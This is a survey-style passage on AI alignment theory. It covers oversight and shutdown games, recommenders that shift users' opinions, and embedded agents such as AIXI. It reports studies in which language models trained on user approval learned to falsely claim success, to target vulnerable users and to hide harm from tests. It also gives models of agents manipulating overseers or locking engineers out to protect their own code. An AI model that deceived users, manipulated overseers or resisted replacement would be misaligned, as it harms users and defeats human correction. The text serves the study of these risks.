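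Others keep the human as a player. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises an earlier version of the off-switch game for not letting the robot learn the human's preferences, and has the human send a message about them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends this approach to shutdown by having the human send her shutdown command along with her preferences. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the human has limited capacity for oversight and must decide when to use it. This model doesn't rely on the agent being uncertain about what the human wants.

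Assistance games are also becoming easier to solve. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which *The Oversight Game* credits with the first scalable method, demonstrated it in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *AssistanceZero* suggests that assistance games could remove the incentives to deceive that exist when developers train assistants on human feedback. Carey's examples suggest that removing them would also require a sound model of what people might want.

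In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) examines an agent that treats its goal as settled and expects no benefit from correction. For such an agent, oversight has only downsides, as in the last row of the table of error rates, where waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time would lose 0.3. Clark argues that giving the agent the goal of human welfare would not solve this. That goal rules out destroying humanity, but not manipulating the few people who can override the agent. If ten people in a million hold that power and everyone's welfare counts equally, the total would fall by only 0.001% even if those ten lost all of their welfare. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that expects oversight to correct its mistakes, and Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common it is for agents to treat their goals as settled.

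Researchers also disagree about what a corrigible agent should do when it notices a problem itself. Nayebi penalises an agent for switching itself off, and a common definition of the shutdown problem requires that agents neither prevent nor cause the shutdown button being pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the ban on causing it, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to shut it down.

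## Whether a user's opinions are fixed or something the system can change

The articles the news assistant shows its readers may change what they believe and enjoy, and so what they click on next. An analyst can ignore this and treat the reader as a fixed part of the environment, or include the reader's opinions in the state. This choice can change which article the analyst ranks best.

Suppose the assistant can show two kinds of article, A and B. A reader clicks on A with probability 0.5, and seeing it changes nothing. The reader initially clicks on B with probability 0.4, but seeing it shifts the reader's opinions. From then on, the reader clicks on B with probability 0.8 and still clicks on A with probability 0.5.

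| What the model includes | Expected clicks from A | Expected clicks from B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reader, one step | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |
| Fixed reader, two steps | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |
| Changeable reader, one step | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |
| Changeable reader, two steps | 1.0 | 1.2 | B |

B scores higher only if the model allows the reader to change and includes clicks far enough ahead for that change to make up for B's fewer initial clicks. If later clicks are discounted by a factor γ, B scores higher when 0.4 + 0.8γ exceeds 0.5 + 0.5γ, which requires γ above one third.

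The reader is the same person in all four rows. Switching rows in an analysis does not change the assistant. But engineers can also build the difference into the system, for example by training it on a reader's total clicks over a week instead of on each click separately, and the assistant may then switch from A to B.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues reward a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. This removes the path through changed opinions from the recommender's influence diagram, and so removes its incentive to control those opinions. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it looks for posts the user would like given their original opinions. Under this reward, B would earn the news assistant a predicted 0.4 every time, and the assistant would choose A however far ahead it looked.

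Kenton and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from the same diagram, because the diagram doesn't show where the click model came from. Suppose the engineers estimate one click rate for each kind of article from past records. Some of the people who saw B had seen it before, and it had already shifted them. If these people make up a fraction f of the records for B, the estimated rate is

0.4(1 − f) + 0.8f = 0.4 + 0.4f.

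Once f exceeds one quarter, the model predicts more clicks for B than for A. At one half, it predicts 0.6. The assistant then shows B, even if it plans only one step ahead and its objective doesn't refer to changed opinions.

If seeing B had raised readers' click rate only to 0.5, the same records would have given an estimate of 0.45, and the assistant would have shown A. Its policy therefore depends on how strongly articles change people. A mechanised causal graph would show this dependence, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence on the user.

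Training the click model on the right data would fix this. Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own. In this example, that would mean training the model only on readers whom B had not yet shifted, which gives 0.4 again. Kenton and colleagues think Everitt and colleagues probably had a procedure like this in mind, so the dispute is mainly about whether a diagram can establish that the proposal is safe.

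The repair is hard to maintain. If engineers retrain the click model on each week's traffic, it will again include the influence of earlier recommendations. But a model that is never retrained won't reflect changes in readers' interests that have nothing to do with the assistant.

Developers are now building much more detailed models of users from engagement records. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) starts with 636 million engagement events by 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform, filtered to 435,000 samples that each contain a history of 150 steps. A language model learns to predict from a user's history whether the user will like, share, save, dislike or comment on the next item. Such a model can learn how earlier items alter later reactions, whereas the single click rate averages over changed and unchanged readers.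 A recommender trained against it over several steps could therefore be in the situation in the last row of the table, where changing the reader increases its reward.

### Ignoring the effects that pass through opinions

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, generalises the idea of rewarding predicted clicks. It divides the state into a robust part and a delicate part. A variable is delicate if it is hard to say which of its values deserve reward and if deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs may be delicate, since even writing down a ranking of beliefs for a machine to promote might be unethical. A path-specific objective doesn't need such a ranking, because it rewards the agent only for effects that don't pass through the delicate variables.

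Let Z be the delicate part of the state, a the action under consideration and ā a default action. The agent chooses a to maximise

E[U(a, Z(ā))],

the expected utility if a had its usual effects on everything except Z, while Z developed as it would have after ā. If the default is to show A, the reader's opinions stay where they were in this calculation. Two showings of B are then worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and two of A are worth 1.0, so even an assistant that looks ahead shows A.

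In one example from the paper, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. The path-specific agent evaluates the short path as though the person were still standing there, so it treats the path as blocked and takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It responds to the person's position but doesn't move the person to earn more. Similarly, a path-specific news assistant could still adapt to readers whose opinions had changed for reasons of their own.

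Designers can estimate how the delicate state would have developed in three ways. They can simulate a policy they trust, write a rule for how the state normally changes, or freeze it at its current value. Rewarding the clicks of the original user is an example of freezing, and it works only if opinions would not have changed much. Simulation is the most principled option but needs an accurate simulator. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't establish the effect of an action along selected paths, because nobody can observe the same reader both after seeing B and after not seeing it.

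The method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. The paper's simulated recommender does not meet this condition, because users' preferences drifted even when it chose topics at random. All three ways of setting the default did slow the drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Designers can disprove stability with a single example, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove it.

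### Which version of the user should the system serve?

Even with a perfect model of how readers change, designers would have to decide whose judgement counts when a reader's earlier and later selves disagree. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduce a formal model for this question, the dynamic reward MDP. It adds a variable θ for everything about a person that affects how they judge events, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ along with the rest of the state:

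P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so two versions of the same person can score the same event differently.

In the main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob currently never wants to see them, even if he were to become a believer, but as a believer he would always want to see them. The first step of exposure scores −100 by his current preferences, and each later step scores 100 by his new ones. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the total is zero after two steps of exposure and positive after three. No policy is best according to both versions of Bob. Even with θ added to the state, someone still has to choose which reward function applies.

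Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose. The table applies each to two steps of the news example. A reader's chance of clicking stands for that reader's approval, and showing the reader nothing counts as inaction.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Article shown |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The reader at each step | B |
| Final reward | The reader at the end, for every step | B |
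| Initial reward | The reader at the start, for every step | A |
| Natural shifts reward | The reader as they would have become without the system | A |
| Constrained real-time reward | The reader at each step, but the system must not alter how the reader develops | A |
| Myopic reward | The present reader, for the present step only | A |
| Privileged reward | One version of the reader that the designers select | Depends on the version |
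| ParetoUD | Every version the reader could become | Either |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's current state. Final reward gives even more scope for influence. Under it, two showings of B are worth 1.6, because the changed reader also approves of the first one in retrospect, and manipulating Bob is favoured even when there is only one step. Standard training on human feedback resembles final reward, because people rate an answer only after it could have persuaded them.

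Initial reward can lock people into their original preferences, even though it seems to remove the problem. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one and try to win him back if he changes his mind. Initial reward also doesn't reliably prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though his later self rates every step at −10. The proposal to reward predicted clicks could have the same faults, because it also judges everything by the original user.

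Natural shifts reward allows for changes that would have happened anyway, but it does not aim to help people improve beyond them, and it also gives the wrong result in Derek's case. Constrained real-time reward rules out all influence, so in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, its only optimal policy is to do nothing. Privileged reward works if the designers choose the right version of the person, but how to choose that version was the original problem.

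Myopic reward avoids B in the news example, but a short horizon can also encourage harmful influence. Clickbait gets clicks today but makes users distrust the site later. A system that optimises only for the next step will show it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But longer horizons also make other kinds of influence possible. For a simple class of models with two reward functions, in which the person can't return to the first after changing to the second, Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward always creates an incentive to influence the person if the horizon is long enough and the long-run average reward is higher after the change.

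ParetoUD, their own proposal, accepts a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction ("UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable"). It then rejects any of those policies if another is better for one version and no worse for the rest. For Bob, only inaction qualifies. For the news assistant, the result depends on what the designers count as inaction. If it means showing nothing, both versions of the reader prefer either article to inaction, and ParetoUD doesn't choose between them. If it means leaving up a standard front page of A articles, the original reader rates that at 1.0 and B at 0.8, so ParetoUD forbids B.

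These examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that it often will. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designers know every reward function and how it changes. Real designers know much less, so the assumption strengthens the conclusion that no objective is satisfactory in general. Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that assistance is hopeless, since people manage without a theory to help friends whose preferences change.

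Later work has turned from finding the right objective to limiting influence directly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalisation can repeat the old mistake by treating an assistant's current estimate of a user's preferences as a fixed target. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a cap, both at each step and in total, on how far a system may move someone's preferences from where a baseline policy would have left them. Without the limit on the total, a system could turn A readers into B readers through many small shifts. But the cap requires a baseline, and the paper accepts that the appropriate one depends on culture and on a person's stage of development.

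### What models learn from users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn to manipulate people who rate them. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, it talked to users played by other models, which gave a thumbs up or down. Training favoured the kinds of reply that had earned approval. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings they tested.

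In the booking setting, the model's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the model admitted this, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In the advice setting, an undecided user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then acted before rating the rest of the conversation. The harmful choice felt good in the simulation, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the therapy setting, users already wanted to do something harmful and approved of encouragement, which the model learned to give. In the political setting, the model learned to agree with users' views, even extreme ones.

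The user's beliefs about the booking and decisions about smoking affect the rating, so the model has an incentive to influence them. In the therapy setting, however, the rating comes straight after the reply, so nothing that happens to the user afterwards affects the objective. The model can do serious damage there even though it has no incentive to cause it.

When only 2% of users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the model also learned to target them using details in their background, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. When another model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped falsely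 claiming success but learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

The users in this experiment were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call the feedback in the advice setting unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real users who reward bad behaviour would be enough for a system to learn manipulation. They also expected longer horizons to make manipulation more effective, but training became unstable when they tried horizons of up to ten steps.

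A test at Meta provides evidence from real users, though of a milder effect. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a "Love" reaction, which about 0.1% of replies receive. They then trained the chatbot using these predictions as a reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live comparison with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on the prediction raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. Replies also became more cheerful. Users often give Love reactions as they end a conversation, and when the weight was too high, the chatbot learned to add repetitive, affectionate goodbyes.

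The engineers had fitted their predictor to past users' reactions, which is the arrangement Kenton and colleagues warn about. The predictor was also accurate. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of Love reactions. An accurate model of what users approve of doesn't prevent a system from exploiting that approval. But Han and colleagues measured reactions, not opinions, so their results don't show whether the chatbot changed what anyone believed.

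In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models to win over audiences of 20 simulated people. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and the audience chose between competing versions. In the variant below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The figures are the percentages of messages in which another model detected a problem.

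| Behaviour | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

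Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. In the last row, Llama became more honest while also winning more often, so pressure to please an audience doesn't always produce deception. In sales, real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The simulated audience's opinions never changed from one message to the next. Like the therapy setting, the experiment shows models learning to exploit people as they are, rather than to change them for later gain.

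Evidence from ordinary use suggests that real users sometimes approve of replies that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe type, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three effects received a thumbs up more often than average. A model trained to judge helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes rated the more harmful reply higher.

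The study is observational, so it doesn't show that training on approval caused these conversations, but it is relevant to the choice between Carroll and colleagues' objectives. In roughly 50 cases, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs that Claude had supported. Most went on believing them, so final reward would count those conversations as successes. In another 50 or so, users had sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and they often regretted it immediately. A thumbs up given before the message was sent would not have reflected that regret.

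### Whether manipulation requires an incentive

Researchers disagree about whether a system manipulates people only if it has an incentive to change them. Farquhar and colleagues say an agent intentionally influences a variable if it has an incentive to do so and does. Other definitions depend only on effects. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, classify manipulative outputs by what they do to users, such as shaping what users believe or drawing them into longer conversations. Sharma and colleagues likewise define disempowerment by what happens to the user. Carroll and colleagues take a position in between. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how the person's reward function develops, compared with inaction. Such changes count even if they don't raise the reward.

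Looking for intent in a model's written reasoning doesn't resolve the disagreement. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and often justified deceiving the user on the same grounds. Such reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply.

Retraining the system under different conditions is more informative. Suppose three news assistants all show B and change their readers equally. The first plans two steps ahead. The second looks only one step ahead but relies on a click rate from old records. The third also looks one step ahead, but its readers click on B with probability 0.55 from the start. If B stopped changing people and the engineers retrained all three assistants on fresh data, the first would switch to A, because B would earn 0.8 over two steps instead of 1.2. The second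 would also switch, because its estimate for B would fall to 0.4. The third would keep showing B.

The two assistants that switch were influencing readers in a goal-directed way by Kenton and colleagues' standard, and the one that didn't switch was not. All three did the same thing to their readers under a definition based on effects. The distinction still matters to the engineers, because each assistant needs a different remedy. A path-specific objective would correct the planner, and cleaner records would correct the assistant that relies on them. Neither remedy would change the assistant whose readers preferred B all along. To protect those readers, the engineers would have to measure how their opinions change and decide how much change to allow.

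## What changes when the agent is part of the world it models

Every week, engineers overwrite the file containing the policy that chooses the news assistant's articles. An analyst could model the readers in complete detail and still leave this event out, because most formal models don't allow anything in the world to change the policy. Modelling the policy as part of the world changes conclusions about whether an agent will protect itself, what it can learn about its own behaviour, and how it will treat a copy of itself.

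### AIXI and its fixed policy

Much of the theory starts from AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a formal ideal of general intelligence. AIXI doesn't know which environment it faces, so it predicts with a weighted mixture of every environment that a program can represent:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ_ν w_ν(h) ν(e | h, a).

Here h is the history so far, a is the next action, and e is the percept that follows, an observation together with a reward. Each environment ν starts with weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Its weight then rises or falls according to how well it predicts. Suppose a 10-bit environment gives each percept a probability of one half, and a 20-bit environment predicts every percept with certainty. The 10-bit environment starts with 1,024 times the weight, and after ten percepts their weights are equal. AIXI chooses the first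 action of the best plan under the whole mixture.

Actions enter this formula only as inputs, so each hypothesis describes how the world responds to actions but not what produces them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) states the premise that AIXI's policy is fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. AIXI could still learn that a certain computer runs a program much like its own, and could predict what the room would look like after someone smashed that computer. But it would plan as though the same formula would choose every action after that. A news assistant built this way would plan next month's articles as though its present policy would pick them, no matter how many times it had been retrained.

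### Death as missing probability

AIXI's mathematics contains a gap that can stand for death. Some programs run forever without producing another output, and no general procedure can weed them out. The environments in the mixture are therefore semimeasures, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall,

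L(h, a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h, a),

as the probability that the agent dies after action a. If an environment gives one possible percept a probability of 0.5 and the only other one 0.4, the agent dies with probability 0.1. The interpretation is natural because a policy needs a new percept before it can choose another action.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises expected reward treats this kind of death exactly like a state it can never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step. The designers don't set that 0, so it stays the same when they change the scale of the other rewards.

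For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 might have three plans. It can work safely for a reward of 0.8 per step. It can work faster for 0.9 per step, with a 10% chance of dying before it receives each reward. Or it can take an action that kills it at once. Now suppose the designers subtract 1 from every reward.

| Plan | Original rewards | Rewards minus 1, death as missing probability | Rewards minus 1, death as an explicit state |
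|---|---|---|---|
| Work safely | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| Work faster | 4.26 | −0.47 | −5.74 |
| Die at once | 0 | 0 | −10 |

In an ordinary model, subtracting a constant does not change behaviour. The last column shows this, since each plan loses 10 and the order stays the same. In the middle column, the order reverses because the subtraction lowers the value of being alive but not the value of being dead. The agent used to prefer safety and now prefers the plan that kills it soonest.

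Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that means certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. They suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a safe way to end itself is a hard design problem.

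AIXI itself doesn't know the true environment, and its evidence about death is biased because it only sees histories that it survived. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under one, every step carries a 10% risk of death. The other makes the same predictions about percepts but carries no risk. Each step that AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9. After 20 steps, the probability of that hypothesis has fallen from 50% to about 11%, and after 50 steps to about 0.5%, even if the real risk is 10% per step. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, along the path it actually follows, tends to zero whether or not the environment is safe.

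An agent comes to regard itself as immortal only if it takes risks and survives them. If a cliff is the only danger and AIXI never jumps, the two hypotheses predict its experience equally well, so it continues to believe that jumping might kill it.

Missing probability represents only the case in which percepts stop, so it doesn't cover a retrained news assistant that still receives clicks but chooses articles by a different rule.

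### When the world can rewrite the agent

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and write the agent's code. At each step, the agent proposes its next program and the environment returns the one that will actually run. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs this program. They also define a survival agent, which earns 1 for each step when its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

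They then return to the reward-seeking agent, which uses a delusion box to set its own reward to 1. They suppose that the environment can replace the agent's code with that of a "simpleton", which always does the same thing and sets the box to 0. The agent then receives full reward exactly when its code is intact, so its best policy is the same as the survival agent's.

Suppose that after each step there is a 0.2 probability that engineers replace the agent's code with the simpleton's, and that the agent could lock them out by working at it for two steps. The box keeps giving it reward during those steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are as follows.

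| Model | Leave the engineers alone | Lock them out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing can change the agent's code | 10 | 10 |
| Engineers can replace the code | 3.57 | 6.90 |

An analyst using the first model would conclude that an agent with a falsified reward is useless but harmless to the engineers. In the second model, the same objective gives the agent a strong reason to act against them.

Ring and Orseau argue for the equivalence only in a special case with two possible programs, and for an optimal agent that already knows its environment. They expect a learning agent to end up behaving similarly but don't prove it. The case is less clear for the goal-seeking agent, which blinds itself when it uses the box. It might first seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. A knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but survival alone isn't enough for it, because intact code doesn't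 guarantee that it will learn anything.

Even the survival agent can protect itself badly. If one action deletes its program for a single step and then restores it, the agent may conclude that the action is dangerous and never try it again. It then won't find out if the environment later changes and the action becomes harmless or useful.

The outside computer is the last remnant of the dualistic model. In 2012 Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed it and let the environment compute the agent as well as store it. Let πₜ be the agent's entire state at time t, including its program and memory. Its value is

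V(π_<t) = Σ_πₜ ρ(πₜ | π_<t) [γₜ u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)],

where ρ gives the probability of each next state, u is utility, and γₜ is the discount weight. The best agent is the initial program π₁, up to some maximum length, with the highest value.

This equation contains no actions or observations. In the models of earlier sections, the agent chooses at every step. Here the programmers make the only choice when they write π₁, and the world's dynamics determine everything afterwards. An influence diagram of this model would have one decision node, for the programmers' choice, so the graphical criteria could show what the programmers have an incentive to control, but not what the running program has an incentive to control.

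Orseau and Ring illustrate the model with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. The agent is a square patch of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may destroy the heart, so a good initial patch has to dodge or deflect them. The heart may drift out of the original square, and after a few steps there may be no clear line between the agent and the rest of the grid. The term πₜ in the formula then refers only to the region of the grid that the utility function inspects.

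The model's generality is also a weakness. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that it makes reasoning about an agent's actions less explicit. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) also consider agents simulated within a world like the Game of Life. They prove that if the cells holding an agent's internal state depend on outside cells only through a designated input region, the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory acting on a POMDP. Under that condition, the older, dualistic boundary still accurately describes an embedded agent. The condition fails if a glider reaches the internal cells by any other route, or if an engineer edits the news assistant's file.

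### Learning about one's own actions

An obvious way to embed AIXI is to let it predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study this design, which they call joint AIXI. It treats the whole history of actions and percepts as the output of one unknown program, and predicts the next percept by conditioning on the history so far, including the action it has just chosen. Its own actions therefore count as evidence about the world, and hypotheses that gave the chosen action a higher probability gain weight relative to those that gave it a lower one.

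Joint AIXI can fail in a very simple environment with two actions, 0 and 1, where the percept is a reward equal to the action. Ordinary AIXI soon learns to predict this reward. Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier result on sequence prediction to show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on the right prediction. No computer program can generate these sequences, but AIXI's own choices are not computable either, so its history may lie outside the set of histories that its hypotheses can produce.

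The failure disappears in deterministic environments if joint AIXI rescales its probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose it gives the correct percept a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.01, with 0.39 missing. Rescaling divides both by 0.61, which raises the probability of the correct percept to 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this change, predictions in any deterministic environment converge to the truth, whatever the actions are.

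Since rescaling fixes the problem, the original version must come to favour the right percept over the wrong one, and the probability it fails to give to the right percept must be missing altogether. Martin and colleagues interpret this missing probability as an expectation of death. On that reading, Joint AIXI would keep expecting to die in an environment that only repeats its actions back to it.

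Neither result establishes how joint AIXI would behave in practice. In the negative result, an adversary chooses the actions, and nobody has shown that joint AIXI's own policy would ever choose such a sequence. The positive result covers only deterministic environments, and Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to random ones.

### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

A more thorough repair makes the agent simple enough for its own hypotheses to include it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that a program can query to learn whether another program, with access to the same oracle, will output 1 with a probability above some threshold. If the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

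The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. Any fixed answer would be false, because the program would output 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no". If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

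With such an oracle, a version of AIXI can consider hypotheses in which the world contains itself and other agents like it, so it can now predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underrated, partly because some reflective oracles can be approximated ever more closely by ordinary computation. The approach's serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so the theory doesn't explain how an agent would reason about making itself faster or smarter.

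Self-AIXI, a 2023 design by Elliot Catt and colleagues, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It chooses only its next action and predicts its later ones from its past behaviour. As it learns that it regularly picks the best available action, it expects to keep doing so, and under certain assumptions it converges to AIXI's behaviour. One assumption is that its own policy is among the policies it considers. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the original work didn't establish this, and that reflective oracles can be used to satisfy it. Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about its policy and its environment separately, so it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about the environment.

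Predicting one's own actions is useful when something can corrupt them. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. Suppose a job in a radioactive room gives a reward of 10 when the robot behaves as planned, but on half of its visits radiation corrupts its actions and the reward is −20. Work elsewhere gives 4. An AIXI-like robot plans its later actions instead of predicting them, so it values entering the room at 10 and keeps going back. A robot that predicts its actions from experience values entering at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 and works elsewhere. Wyeth and Hutter also devised a patch for AIXI that recalculates what the agent meant to do at each step and treats any difference from what it actually did as caused by the environment.

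Some supposed failures of AIXI aren't due to its fixed policy. Nate Soares of MIRI proposed a game in which a box of prizes destroys itself if the agent computes hard enough to give off heat, and argued that AIXI couldn't learn to avoid this. Wyeth replies that a practical approximation of AIXI that controlled its own computations would learn from experience how they affect the box, and that the game would be unfair if it didn't control them. Wyeth adds that the details depend on where the analyst draws the boundary around the approximation.

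An agent that predicts its own actions may also trust itself too little. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent on an island wants to reach a second island and can swim well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Say that staying is worth 0.6, arriving 1 and drowning 0. An agent that plans all its actions jumps in and swims. An agent that predicts its own actions, and gives itself only a 50% chance of swimming, values the jump at 0.5 and stays, so it never gets the evidence that would correct its prediction. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough initial trust in itself acts almost optimally, but has since marked the proof as broken.

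### Trusting a successor

AIXI assumes that its later versions will act well, whereas an embedded agent that is about to rewrite itself has to check that its new version will. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares) examines an agent that checks this by formal proof. The agent takes a safe default action unless it finds a proof that another action is at least as good.

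Suppose this agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so it concludes that waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

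The faulty step is the agent's assumption that whatever its successor proves is true. If both use the same theory, the agent is assuming that its own theory proves only truths, and so never proves a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. A theory that includes the assumption as an axiom is therefore inconsistent and can prove anything, including that waiting is best.

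Removing the assumption creates the opposite problem, the Löbian obstacle. The agent can no longer approve a successor that reasons as it does, even when the rewrite is obviously safe. This helps in the button example, because an agent that can't justify waiting presses the button by default, but in general it would prevent a system from making harmless improvements to itself.

Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. An agent can use a stack of theories, each of which proves that the one below it is reliable, but an agent that starts with the seventh can justify only seven rewrites. A better scheme uses an endless sequence in which each theory proves that the next is reliable, though only about claims that a computer can check up to any given time, such as "the system has not destroyed the world by time t". This lets an agent justify any number of rewrites. The scheme doesn't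 cover claims such as "someone will eventually press the button", because no finite wait can refute them.

Agents that don't use strict proofs can face this problem too. Fallenstein and Soares note that a system that uses probabilities to get around the Löbian obstacle runs into almost the same paradox. The informal argument assumes only that an agent trusts its successor's reasoning enough to leave the job to it.

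### A game between two copies

A copy of an agent can be a later version of it or a second instance running at the same time. Suppose two instances of the same program play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

An analyst who treats the two instances as independent players assumes that the other instance cooperates with some fixed probability q. Cooperating has an expected value of 2q, and defecting has an expected value of 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

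If the choices are linked, q depends on what the first instance does. Let m be the probability that the other instance makes the same choice. Cooperating is worth 2m, and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m.

| Probability of the same choice (m) | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Cooperation is better once m is above three quarters. Identical copies needn't communicate or care about each other for this to hold.

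A mechanised causal graph shows how the two analyses differ. In the ordinary graph, each choice has an arrow to each payoff, and no arrow connects the choices. The mechanised graph adds a node for each player's policy. If the players are copies of each other, it also needs a node for the program they share, with an arrow to each policy.

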